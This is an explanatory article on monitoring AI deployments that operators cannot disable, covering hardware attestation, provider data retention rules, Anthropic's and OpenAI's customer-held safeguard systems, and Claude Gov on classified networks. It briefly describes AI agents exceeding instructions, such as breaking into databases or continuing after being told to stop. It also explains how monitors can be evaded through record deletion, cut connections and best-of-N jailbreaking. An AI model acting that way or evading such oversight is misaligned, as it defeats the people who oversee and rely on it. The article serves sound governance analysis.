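# Tamper-Resistant Monitoring of AI Deployments That Operators Cannot Switch Off

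## Who is monitored, who receives the reports, and what "cannot switch off" means

Tamper-resistant monitoring of AI deployments uses technical, contractual and legal arrangements to make a running AI system report on itself to an outside party. Unlike with ordinary monitoring, whoever runs the system cannot stop, alter or fake the reports without someone noticing or without losing the service. Model makers want such reports to catch misuse, regulators want them to check compliance, and rival states may one day want them to check each other's compliance with a treaty. Much of the underlying technology is already on sale. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty mechanisms for governing AI at the point of use and found a commercial basis in production for fifteen, but rated none of the twenty adequate against a highly capable state that runs the system itself.

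### Ordinary telemetry and its off switch

Telemetry is the automatic sending of measurements and event records from a system to a recipient elsewhere, and it is common in AI software. A typical example is vLLM, an open-source program that runs language models. According to vLLM's *Usage Stats Collection*, the program by default reports which cloud it runs on, the number and type of its GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing), and the architecture of the model it has loaded. Users can stop the reports by setting one environment variable or leaving an empty file in the right folder. Hugging Face's *Collection of Usage Statistics* describes a comparable program that sends a message at startup, another at shutdown, and a heartbeat every 15 minutes in between. A heartbeat is a report sent at fixed intervals even when nothing has happened, so that the recipient can notice when reports stop.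 The developers of such software use the data to improve it. They lose one data point when a customer opts out, and nobody gains much by sending false data.

Ordinary telemetry becomes unreliable once the operator has a reason to hide something. For example, a company might serve a model for a purpose that its licence forbids, or a state might run more chips than it has declared under a treaty. The operator administers the machine, so it can turn the reporting program off or edit what it sends. If reporting is voluntary, the operators with the most to hide will turn it off first, and the recipient will hear mainly from the honest ones. The reports that do arrive are only claims. Ordinary telemetry provides what Ansari calls monitoring, which produces evidence of what a system did, but not verification, which gives grounds for believing that evidence.

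### Operators, providers and recipients

The operator is whoever runs a deployment day to day, whether a business customer, a cloud company, an AI developer or a state. The provider is the company that made the model and supplies it to operators. The recipient is whoever is entitled to receive the reports, such as the provider, a chipmaker, a regulator or a treaty partner. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses two terms from computer security for much the same relation, calling the party that tries to show compliance the Prover and the party that checks it the Verifier.

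These roles apply to a particular deployment, and a company can have different roles in different deployments. For example, Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI developer Anthropic, runs on the user's own computer and calls a Claude model over the network. When it connects to Anthropic's own service, it sends usage metrics to Anthropic unless the user opts out, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*. When it reaches Claude models through Google's or Amazon's cloud, those metrics are normally off. Anthropic is the provider in both cases, but whether it also receives reports depends on whose service the tool connects to. Google monitors the Claude models it hosts for abuse, as Ansari notes, so it receives reports on a competitor's model. For its own Gemini models, Google is also the provider, and when its staff use Gemini it is the operator as well. The chip designer NVIDIA collects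 telemetry from customers' data centres and also runs hundreds of thousands of GPUs itself. A state can receive reports from its companies at home and, under a treaty, have to prove its own compliance abroad.

End users, who only type the questions, are not operators. Much of today's abuse monitoring targets end users, and the operator often cooperates with it. Ansari's favourable ratings apply only when the operator cooperates and the users have low to medium capability.

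### Three things that "cannot switch off" can mean

A monitor is tamper-resistant if it is physically or technically hard to interfere with. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose an ambitious design called the flexHEG, a sealed enclosure containing an AI chip and a second processor that can inspect all data going in and out. If anyone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases the secret key it uses to sign its reports and, if configured to do so, blows fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. They are confident that some variant is feasible but concede that early versions may have to compromise on security. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) found only limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice, and noted that AI chips need heavy cooling and fast links to neighbouring chips, both of which have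 to pass through the enclosure wall.

A much simpler way to make interference hard is to keep the monitor on a machine that the operator does not control. Turning off telemetry in Claude Code does not stop prompts from reaching the server that answers them, and the contract determines how long the provider keeps them. Similarly, users of the code editor Zed can disable the reports that their own computers send, but not the ones that Zed's servers collect when they use its hosted AI features. A customer can avoid such a log only by leaving the service. The company that runs the server can still switch the log off, so "cannot switch off" always refers to a particular party.

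Tamper-evident monitors meet a less demanding standard: they do not prevent interference, but any interference leaves a trace that the recipient will see. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that this is the right standard for AI hardware, by analogy with the verification work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Nuclear practice also offers a way to interpret missing reports. As Baker and colleagues note, a Verifier can presume that a party that refuses to cooperate has broken the rules.

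Evidence of tampering is useful only if it reaches the right person and the operator wants to avoid leaving it. OpenShift, a platform from the software company Red Hat for running applications on a company's servers, raises an alert when someone disables part of its reporting. But according to Red Hat's *Remote health monitoring with connected clusters*, that alert goes to the customer's own alerting system. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) distinguishes overt adversaries from covert ones, who have to fear that a later check will uncover an earlier deception, and tamper evidence deters only the covert ones.

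The phrase can also mean that an operator who interferes with the monitoring loses its service or licence. An early version of OpenShift worked this way, more or less as a side effect. Red Hat's *Opting out of Telemetry* told customers how to disable the reports but warned that they could not then register their purchase, because registration depended on the same connection. Red Hat has since dropped the penalty, and customers without a connection can register by hand. A flexHEG would impose a penalty on purpose. The second processor could block any chip that had missed a regular firmware update, due perhaps every three months. This sort of monitoring works only if the recipient can withhold something the operator values more than avoiding the reports.

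Hosted AI services do well on two of these counts, at least against their customers, who can't reach the server's log or refuse logging and keep the service. Monitoring is much weaker on hardware that the operator owns. NVIDIA announced its fleet-monitoring service in December 2025 as opt-in, customer-installed and read-only, and added that its GPUs have no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. The service gives operators a dashboard and provides tamper evidence for a chip's configuration, but only for as long as they leave the software running. Baker and colleagues expect that determined parties will be able to get round monitors built into or attached to AI chips until research has made substantial progress. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that mutual verification can break down even if nobody subverts a monitor, because states need only think subversion likely enough. They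 are then left with more burdensome options: full visibility into each other's workloads, or chips powered off while a rival's inspectors watch.

### Hashes, signatures, roots of trust and trusted execution environments

A hash function H turns a file m of any length into a string H(m) of fixed length, often 256 bits, called the file's hash. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different one, and for a sound function nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. A recipient who holds only H(m) can therefore tell later whether the operator has altered m. Hashes can also hide content. Red Hat receives some information about customers' workloads as hashes, which lets it look for software with known weaknesses without seeing sensitive details. The content is not hidden if the possible inputs are few enough to guess, since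 anyone can hash the guesses and compare.

A digital signature uses two linked keys. The signer keeps the private key and computes s = Sign(private key, H(m)), where H(m) is a hash of the record m. Anyone with the public key can run Verify(public key, m, s), which succeeds only if the holder of the private key signed exactly that m. This shows where the record came from and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the record is true. A faulty sensor whose key is intact can sign wrong readings, and those signatures will still be valid.

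The manufacturer sets a secret key in each chip when making it, and vouches that the corresponding public key belongs to a real chip and not to a program imitating one. The secret key is called the root of trust because every later check depends on it. In NVIDIA's H100 chip, as Ansari describes in the hardware paper, the manufacturer fuses keys onto the GPU, and the startup process verifies that the firmware carries a valid signature. The chip can then issue an attestation, a signed statement about its identity and the software it has loaded. Nothing in the scheme checks the root itself, so if the key leaks or the manufacturer lies, every later check will still pass.

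A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the machine's own administrator. This makes it the natural place to run monitoring code on a machine that the monitored party owns. The protection fails if the isolation is broken, and researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in one well-known design, whose history Ansari calls cautionary.

### One record, from measurement to consequence

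NVIDIA released its monitoring service as Fleet Intelligence in May 2026. Among other things, the service checks daily that each GPU has a known, unmodified configuration. This check is a good example because NVIDIA describes most of its steps.

1. Measure. A small program, which the operator installs on each server, obtains measurements from the GPU. The operator can break this step by never installing the program, or by removing it.
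2. Sign. The GPU signs the measurements with a key that traces back to NVIDIA's root of trust. An operator without the key cannot forge the signature, so the party to worry about is the manufacturer, or anyone who has obtained a key.
3. Store. Every record sits somewhere before it leaves, if only for a moment. On the operator's machine, the operator can delete it, and a signature is no protection against deletion.
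4. Send. The program passes the evidence over a secure channel to NVIDIA's attestation service. The operator controls the connection at its end; a network company or a government could also cut it.
5. Check. The service compares the evidence with reference values that NVIDIA generates when it builds the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. Here the recipient is the weak point, through wrong reference values or plain inattention.
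6. Act. The result appears on the customer's own dashboard, and what follows is up to the customer. That is sensible in a maintenance tool and useless against a dishonest operator.

In a regulatory version, whoever can cut off the service or impose a penalty would take the last step, and that need not be the recipient of the reports. Baker and colleagues point out that the IAEA does the verification and then refers apparent violations to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. A body of that kind can do its own work perfectly and still see no action taken. The checking step also requires more than a valid signature. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), the Verifier must establish that the Prover could not have tampered with the evidence as it was produced, and that the claims are accurate and consistent with one another.

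The operator can break three of the six steps, and cryptography alone fixes none of them. A dishonest party will cheat where detection is least likely, so if the chances of detection at the various points are p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the chance of catching it is min(p₁, …, pₙ). A stronger signature therefore doesn't help while the operator can pull a cable unnoticed. Baker and colleagues make this argument about the separate goals of a treaty's verification system, with the caveat that small violations at several points can add up. The argument also applies to the steps of a reporting chain.

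### What a deployment can report

The record that travels along the chain can be anything from a chip's identity to a full transcript.

| Signal | What it can show | How much it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | Which physical chip sent a report, and whether a registered chip is still in service | Little: the size and make-up of the fleet |
| Location | Roughly where a chip is, or which region served a request | Little for a commercial site, a good deal for a military one |
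| Power use | That a large computation is running, and for how long | Little: scale and schedule |
| Type of workload | Whether chips are training a model, answering requests or doing something else | Moderate: research and business plans |
| Usage volume | How much each account uses, and sudden changes | Moderate: commercial scale and customers' habits |
| Prompts and outputs | What people asked and what the model answered | Very much: personal data, trade secrets, legal and medical matters |
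| Agents' actions | Which tools, files and outside systems an AI agent used | Very much: internal systems and sometimes passwords |
| Incidents | What went wrong, and how the operator understood it | Varies with the account; may identify victims and unrepaired flaws |

The methods in the rows that reveal the least information also leave the most questions open. Any power meter would register the roughly 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day used to train the language model BLOOM, but a meter cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often detection by power use raises false alarms. Software that classifies workloads from several signals has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, but only in cooperative settings. Nobody has systematically tested such software on operators who disguise their work. For location, timed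 exchanges with servers at known places put a physical limit on how far away a chip can be. Ansari notes in the paper on deployment that a provider's regional record is less informative, since it shows where a request entered and where the service routed it, but not which hardware did the computing.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a trade-off between access and technical maturity. Inspectors can classify an operator's workloads without much new research if they may read large amounts of its code, but methods that reveal less need a great deal of research. Wide access also carries a risk. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn that careless designs could give governments a new means of surveillance.

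### Where models run

How much of the chain lies in the operator's hands depends mostly on where the model runs.

- On the provider's servers, the provider handles every request because it has to answer it. The operator holds only the software that sends the requests.
- In a rented cloud, the cloud company controls the machines and can meter them, while the operator controls much of what runs on them. The provider may receive very little.
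- On the operator's own machines, a monitor is present only because the operator installed it or because someone built it into the hardware.
- On an isolated network, with no outside connection, nothing can leave automatically. Reports travel by hand or wait for an inspector.
- With downloaded weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the operator can run the model on any suitable machine, and the provider has no account to close.

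The settings overlap, since many downloaded models run in rented clouds. All of them require the recipient to know that the hardware exists. The recipient expects no heartbeat from undeclared compute, meaning AI hardware whose existence or location the recipient does not know, and so cannot notice that one is missing. Baker and colleagues treat the search for undeclared compute as a separate task from checking the machines that a party has declared.

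## Hosted models: monitoring as a condition of access

A hosted model runs on servers owned by its provider or by a cloud company that resells it, and the operator reaches it over the network. An operator could break the measuring, storing and sending of records in NVIDIA's monitoring service, but with a hosted model all three can happen on a machine that someone else runs.

Enforcement is easy for the same reason. The provider controls the server that receives and answers requests, so it can check an account's settings first and refuse the request if they don't comply. By contrast, a recipient who notices a missing heartbeat from a distant data centre still has to find a way to penalise the operator.

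This monitoring covers only what reaches the provider's server. A provider can read the code its model wrote but can't see what the operator later did with it. When an AI agent works on the operator's computer, its actions appear in the traffic because the model needs the result of each action to choose the next one. But the provider sees those actions only as the operator's software reports them. The provider also learns nothing from deployments on networks it can't reach, including some military deployments.

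### Misuse that no single request reveals

Providers already screen requests one at a time. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, reads the prompt or the answer and can block it. Because this check happens while the server handles the request, it is compatible with zero data retention (ZDR), a contract setting under which the provider does not store a customer's prompts and outputs after answering.

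This kind of screening does badly against misuse spread over many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt that the model should refuse, hoping that one will work. Suppose each variation independently has a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is then 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A classifier that keeps no record of earlier requests assesses each of the 300 separately, even though anyone who read a few dozen of them together would recognise the attack.

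In other cases, no single request is suspicious. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* gives an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Similarly, when a thief uses a company's stolen password or access key, each request looks ordinary, and only a change in the account's habits reveals the theft. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also described an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one AI agent delegated attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

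An agent may also do wrong itself by exceeding its instructions. For instance, it might exploit a software flaw to get into a database, or carry on after its user has told it to stop. Both are easier to recognise from a whole session than from a single step.

Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information over time. How long it must keep that information is less clear. Anthropic has argued for storing data for a meaningful period, but Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* observes that it has not argued for 30 days in particular.

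### Anthropic's retention rule of June 2026

Anthropic put its rule into effect on June 9, 2026, for two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable is generally available and has additional safeguards, particularly in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is available only to approved partners. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company calls the models under the rule "covered models" and had added the 5.1 and 5.2 versions of both by November.

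The rule requires that all prompts sent to a covered model, and all its outputs, be stored for at least 30 days, wherever a customer buys access. It changed nothing for individual subscribers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept. It did affect organisations that had negotiated ZDR, and as first published it gave them no way to opt out. They could keep ZDR for older models only by separating that use from their use of covered models. On Anthropic's own platform, they had to turn on retention for each workspace that would use a covered model. On Microsoft's cloud, where the setting applies to a whole subscription, they had to open a second subscription.

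By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations. Only a small group of approved reviewers can get access, through a controlled process, for example when an automated system has flagged a conversation for potential harm. A log records each access, and Anthropic describes it as tamper-proof, meaning that reviewers cannot suppress or alter its entries. Anthropic automatically deletes the data after 30 days unless its safety systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Anthropic's general policy allows it to keep flagged material for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

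The rule therefore includes two monitoring systems, one for customers, who can't interfere with it, and one for Anthropic's reviewers. Customers mostly have to trust the second, because Anthropic both runs the log and employs the people whose access it records. Eligible organisations can reduce that dependence by adding their own encryption keys and receiving records of who looked at their data.

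### How a reseller enforces the rule

Many companies reach Claude through a cloud company, so they could easily avoid the rule if resellers did not apply it. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to models from many providers through its Bedrock service. AWS's *Data retention* describes the enforcement in enough detail to trace what happens to a request.

Every customer account has a retention mode, and so can each project within the account. There are four possible values:

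- `none`: AWS stores nothing and shares nothing.
- `default`: the model's own policy applies. AWS may keep data to look for abuse, but the model's provider does not receive it.
- `provider_data_share`: AWS may keep the data and share it with the provider.
- `inherit`: this level expresses no preference and defers to the next one up.

Each model in turn has a list of the modes it allows. When a request arrives, Bedrock works out which mode applies and compares it with the list:

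effective mode = the first value other than `inherit` in (project, account, model default)

Bedrock answers the request only if the effective mode is on the model's list. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the only mode on the list is `provider_data_share`. If a bank sets its account to `none` and leaves its projects on `inherit`, the effective mode is `none`, so Fable 5 appears as unavailable and Bedrock blocks any request to it. If the bank then sets one project to `provider_data_share`, that project can use Fable 5 and the others keep ZDR. Sharing doesn't extend to other models in the project. Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, accepts `provider_data_share` but doesn't require it, so AWS keeps that model's data and doesn't share it with Anthropic.

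AWS presents this as customer control, which is partly true. Only the customer can switch retention on, and it has to do so explicitly. A company can even forbid its own staff to choose any mode but `none`. But the customer doesn't control which models each mode makes available. An operator can refuse monitoring at any time, but it then immediately loses access to the model that requires it.

The weak point of the rule is that AWS and the model provider can waive it for a favoured customer by adding `none` to the account's permitted modes. They consider exemption requests separately for each account and model. An outside recipient such as a regulator would therefore have to see the exemptions before relying on the rule.

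Anthropic and AWS also give different accounts of where the data goes and how long it is kept. Anthropic has told customers that data retained through Bedrock stays in AWS, whereas AWS tells them that it shares prompts and outputs with Anthropic. Both statements could be true if Anthropic examines the data inside AWS. Anthropic says the data is kept for at least 30 days, while AWS says it is kept for at most 30 days.

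### Enterprise objections

In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that its data retention requirement would be unpopular and could damage its business, especially if competitors did not follow. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Microsoft, which resells the models, restricted their use inside the company. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning benchmark with secret questions, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because the questions would have remained on someone else's servers.

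Willing also reports that banks, hospitals and law firms could not adopt the models because storage would break privacy rules, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). That is too strong as a general statement, since the GDPR permits storage under conditions. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains more specifically that a company that lets a new vendor hold sensitive data has to notify its own customers, amend contracts and satisfy internal rules on storage and auditing. Many firms also handle legally privileged documents, non-public financial information or reports on drug safety, which only certain people may see. According to Help Net Security, these customers objected more to who did the reviewing than to the review itself.

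Stored data can also be stolen or demanded by a court. In *The New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said its ZDR customers were unaffected because it had never kept their data. A promise to delete data after 30 days offers weaker protection than never storing it, because a judge can suspend the deletion.

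Competition then made the objections harder to ignore. On August 19, 2026, OpenAI announced that eligible business customers could continue to use its most capable models with ZDR, and previewed a different method of monitoring. Anthropic announced its own alternative on September 1, less than three months after its rule took effect. Until that alternative was ready, Anthropic offered eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and later on Fable 5.2, for their internal business applications. The customers with the most bargaining power could therefore use those models with only request-by-request screening, which Anthropic had judged insufficient. A provider can make monitoring a condition of access, but customers have to accept it only while they have no comparable model to switch to.

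### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), keeps the 30-day requirement and changes who holds the data. It works roughly as follows.

1. The customer sends a request and the model answers it. Real-time classifiers screen the traffic as before.
2. The service writes an encrypted record to storage in the customer's own cloud account, then deletes its temporary copy. The record can include the prompt, the answer and the model's reasoning.
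3. Anthropic's monitoring software analyses a rolling window of these records for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials.
4. If it finds something, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which goes to the customer's security team.
5. The team examines the flagged conversations, decides what to do and reports back to Anthropic.

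The customer controls the encryption keys, the access rules and the audit log. Its staff still can't browse the records at will, because the service stores them in a protected format they can't read directly, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026). A Safety Case contains no prompts or answers either. Abdullahi explains in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that it lists the category of harm, the case's status and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts.

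Who runs the software depends on where the customer buys access. For Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed deployments, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the data never leaves its environment. Anthropic therefore depends on a reseller to run the monitor, as it already depended on resellers to enforce the retention rule.

In September Anthropic stressed that alerts would go directly to customers and that no Anthropic employee needed to review anything, which left open whether Anthropic would be alerted too. Jon Turow, Anthropic's head of safeguards for its most advanced models, told Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the software does occasional 15-minute scans and that Anthropic also gets an alert, without access to the related data. A customer therefore cannot hide that the software flagged something, but it can misrepresent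 what the conversation contained, and Anthropic has no independent way to check.

A determined customer might also interfere earlier, by deleting records before a scan or withdrawing the key that the software needs to read them. The protected format makes it harder to pick out the incriminating records, but it doesn't prevent a customer from deleting everything. Anthropic could notice missing records, because the requests still pass through a server run by it or its reseller. If the server has answered 10,000 requests and the store holds only 9,000 records, the server can refuse the next request. Anthropic did not explain in its announcement whether EFS compares these counts, or what happens to a customer whose records go missing.

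EFS entered public beta on November 23, 2026. It is available through Anthropic's own platform, Anthropic's platform on AWS, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, with Microsoft's service to follow. Customers have to apply, and Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* says that completing the form does not guarantee access. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but customers pay their cloud company for storage and data transfer. On Anthropic's own platform, EFS covers requests through the main programming interface, the Messages API. It does not automatically extend to uploaded files, batch results or sessions of Anthropic's hosted agents. Exame notes that the details may change during the beta. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that the June rule still applies to non-enterprise subscribers.

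### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing (PSP), also looks for patterns across related requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes two forms of the design. In one, customers with Zero Data Retention (ZDR) keep the content on infrastructure they control. In the other, which was still under development at the time of the preview, OpenAI stores the content encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff do not have.

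Automated software examines the content in either case. When it identifies a risk, the customer receives the full alert and OpenAI receives only its category and severity, which it uses to decide whether to take action against the account. OpenAI's staff do not see the conversation, even after the software has flagged it. A customer who thinks the alert is mistaken can investigate in its own systems and can send OpenAI the relevant material in an appeal. The one exception is that if a classifier detects possible images of child sexual abuse, OpenAI keeps the images for manual review, because the law requires it to report such material.

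The customer can't suppress the signal once the software has produced it. As with EFS, though, the customer could interfere earlier because it controls the store, and OpenAI did not say in its preview what it would do about missing records. The signal's two labels may be enough to justify suspending an account, but not to tell a criminal from a security company testing its own defences. The customer can clear that up by sharing the conversation, so an innocent customer may have to give up some of the privacy that PSP was meant to protect.

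OpenAI was testing PSP with early customers in August and planned to begin the rollout in September. By November, OpenAI's developer documentation listed ZDR with PSP as a separate setting from ordinary ZDR, one that requires customers to set up their own storage and meet further technical requirements. A customer with ZDR is therefore not necessarily monitored across requests. For customers without special approval, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, much as Anthropic does under its rule.

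OpenAI reserves two powers in the same documentation. It can withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for a particular model and keep the content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, where staff don't review it unless the law requires them to. If it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can also let staff read whatever the classifiers flag. These powers partly address the problem of dishonest customers, since OpenAI can demand content when it sees a worrying signal. But it must first notify the customer in writing, which gives a dishonest one time to stop or move elsewhere.

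### Full retention, customer-held data and signals compared

In August, Gogia said the two companies disagreed about evidence, with Anthropic wanting enough content to investigate a case and OpenAI wanting the vendor to hold the alert and leave the case to the customer. With EFS, Anthropic has largely adopted OpenAI's position.

| | Anthropic's June 2026 rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
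|---|---|---|---|
| Where the data sits | With Anthropic or the reselling cloud company | In the customer's cloud account | In the customer's storage, or encrypted in OpenAI's |
| Who holds the keys | Anthropic or the cloud company, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer | The customer |
| Who sees alerts | Anthropic | The customer; Anthropic gets an alert without content | The customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity |
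| Who can read a flagged conversation | Anthropic's approved reviewers | The customer's security team | The customer, and OpenAI if the customer shares it |
| Can the customer suppress reports? | Only by giving up the model | Not an alert already sent, but possibly the records behind future ones | Not a signal already sent, but possibly the records behind future ones |

Full retention should detect the most. The provider's reviewers can look at a flagged conversation and distinguish an attack from a false alarm, and its software can compare accounts that belong to different customers. Comparing accounts matters when an attacker uses keys stolen from several companies. If each company's records are stored separately, software that scans one store at a time will find only that company's part of the pattern, and the provider has to piece the rest together from alerts. An attack is also harder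 to recognise if its steps are too far apart to fall within one scan, and Anthropic did not state the length of its rolling window when it announced EFS. Neither company published a detection rate or a false-alarm rate in its announcement, so the loss in detection without full retention is unknown.

On privacy the order is reversed, but the gap is smaller than the term "zero data retention" suggests. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* distinguishes between data that a company's employees cannot see and data that its systems cannot see. Under both EFS and PSP, software that the provider wrote has to unlock and read the content, and customers have to trust that it sends out only what the provider has promised. In early September neither company had published an independent audit or its software's criteria for classifying something as unsafe. Both had also left open whether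 a court could obtain logs on a customer's servers in a suit against the AI company. OpenAI has since produced a technical white paper on PSP.

How well each design resists the operator depends on whether the operator is the one misbehaving. A bank whose key has been stolen, or whose agent has broken into a database, wants to know about it, and its own security team can probably investigate better than an outsider at Anthropic. Sending that team the alerts loses little and may improve the result. But if the bank itself were the wrongdoer, the suspect would be reviewing the evidence. EFS and PSP both rely on eligibility checks to keep such customers out, and after that on the provider's willingness to cut off a paying customer because of an alert it can't examine. Full retention doesn't require this trust in the customer, so it is the only one of the three suited to a recipient who doubts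 the operator's good faith.

OpenAI is also testing private inference, which would hide prompts and answers from the company even while its servers process them. According to Metz, this is still at the alpha stage. Hosted models are easy to monitor because the provider can read the traffic, and private inference would remove that advantage. Any screening would have to run inside the protected part of the processor, and OpenAI would learn only what the software there reported.

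## Deployments the provider cannot see

Even with private inference, OpenAI would own the servers, so it could still count requests and refuse customers. A provider loses those abilities too when the model runs on someone else's hardware.

If the model runs on the operator's own machines under a contract, the provider knows who has it but receives only the records the operator forwards. On an isolated network, the operator has to carry reports and updates by hand, so a provider that discovers a weakness in its safeguards has to wait for the operator to bring in a new version. With downloaded weights, the provider may not know who the operators are.

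A model trained to refuse certain requests will refuse them as readily on a submarine as in a data centre, at least until someone retrains it. But when it refuses, nobody outside the deployment learns that someone made the request.

### Claude on classified networks

A lawsuit has produced an unusually detailed public account of such a deployment. Since March 2025, the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) has used Claude Gov, Anthropic's set of models for national security customers. Anthropic's usage policy barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans throughout. The Department later demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. When Anthropic refused to drop the two limits, the Department designated it a supply chain risk, a legal label that shuts a company out of military contracts.

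Anthropic challenged the designation, and the appeals court asked whether it could affect its models before or after delivery, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Anthropic gave its answer in Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed on April 22:

- On access, Anthropic's staff can't log into the Department's systems and can't see how the Department uses the model. They can't operate or read any classifiers or other monitoring software there either. Engineers with security clearance may work on a deployed model only if the Department lets them, and under its supervision.
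- On updates, a deployed model is static. It does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot push changes that the Department has not approved. The government tests each model before putting it to use.
- On remote shut-off, Anthropic has no back door and no kill switch.

Anthropic can therefore influence Claude Gov only before delivery. After that, the two limits are contractual promises, and Anthropic has no technical way to enforce them or detect a breach.

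The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a monitoring program in Claude Gov that records risk scores for prompts. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the program cannot block a request or change the model's behaviour. If the Department keeps the scores, an inspector with the right clearance could read them later, but only with the Department's permission.

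Without telemetry, a provider depends on what customers and contractors choose to tell it, and even asking can cause trouble. An Anthropic executive commented to a military software vendor about the use of Claude in an operation, and the Department later listed the comment among its reasons for the designation. The record before the court did not show whether the executive was worried about the operation's legality or about whether Claude could do the job. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already told the Department that the company had no objection.

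### OpenAI's cloud-only agreement

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department in late February 2026, as the dispute with Anthropic came to a head. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the models run only in the cloud and not on "edge devices", meaning computers in the field, such as one inside a drone. OpenAI runs the safeguards itself and can update the classifiers. The company says this arrangement lets it "independently verify" that the Department keeps to three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. Some OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances also work alongside the government. OpenAI could end the contract if the Department broke the terms.

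OpenAI presented this as stronger than relying mainly on usage policies, which it said other companies had done. OpenAI is right that a classifier placed where requests arrive can detect things that a contract clause can't, but the classifier can't check everything the limits cover. The contract forbids *intentional* surveillance of Americans, and it forbids the system from independently directing weapons only where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. Suppose an analyst asks the model to match two lists of phone numbers. The text may not reveal whose numbers they are or why the analyst wants them matched, and the classifier has no other information. The ban on edge devices rules out a weapon that carries the model on board, but a weapon with a working connection could still call a model in the cloud.

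### What outsiders can check

Anthropic's claim to have no access has been tested more severely than most companies' statements about their own products. The government had a strong incentive to disprove it, and in the appeals case it submitted a declaration listing ways in which Anthropic could supposedly affect its models after delivery. By August the government had backed away from that idea, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found Anthropic's evidence unrebutted. Neither Anthropic nor outsiders can check whether the Department respected the two limits.

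Less is public about OpenAI's monitor. OpenAI published several passages of the contract, but they cover only permitted and forbidden uses and do not mention the classifiers, the restriction to the cloud or a right to verify anything. Outsiders therefore have only OpenAI's word that the Department could not have the classifiers weakened or removed. They also cannot find out what the classifiers look for or whether one has ever raised an alert, because that information would probably be classified. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, according to the news site The Information. He was writing about a competitor hours after losing the Department's business, so his opinion is weak evidence, but OpenAI has published little that would refute it.

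OpenAI's arrangement could give the provider far more information than Anthropic's does. Neither arrangement lets outsiders know what the military does with the model.

### The supplier as a risk

The government objected that a supplier able to intervene is itself a danger. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, argued in a memo that the company could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He also accused it of seeking a veto over operations. He later explained that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic denied wanting any such role and said it had offered contract language disclaiming it.

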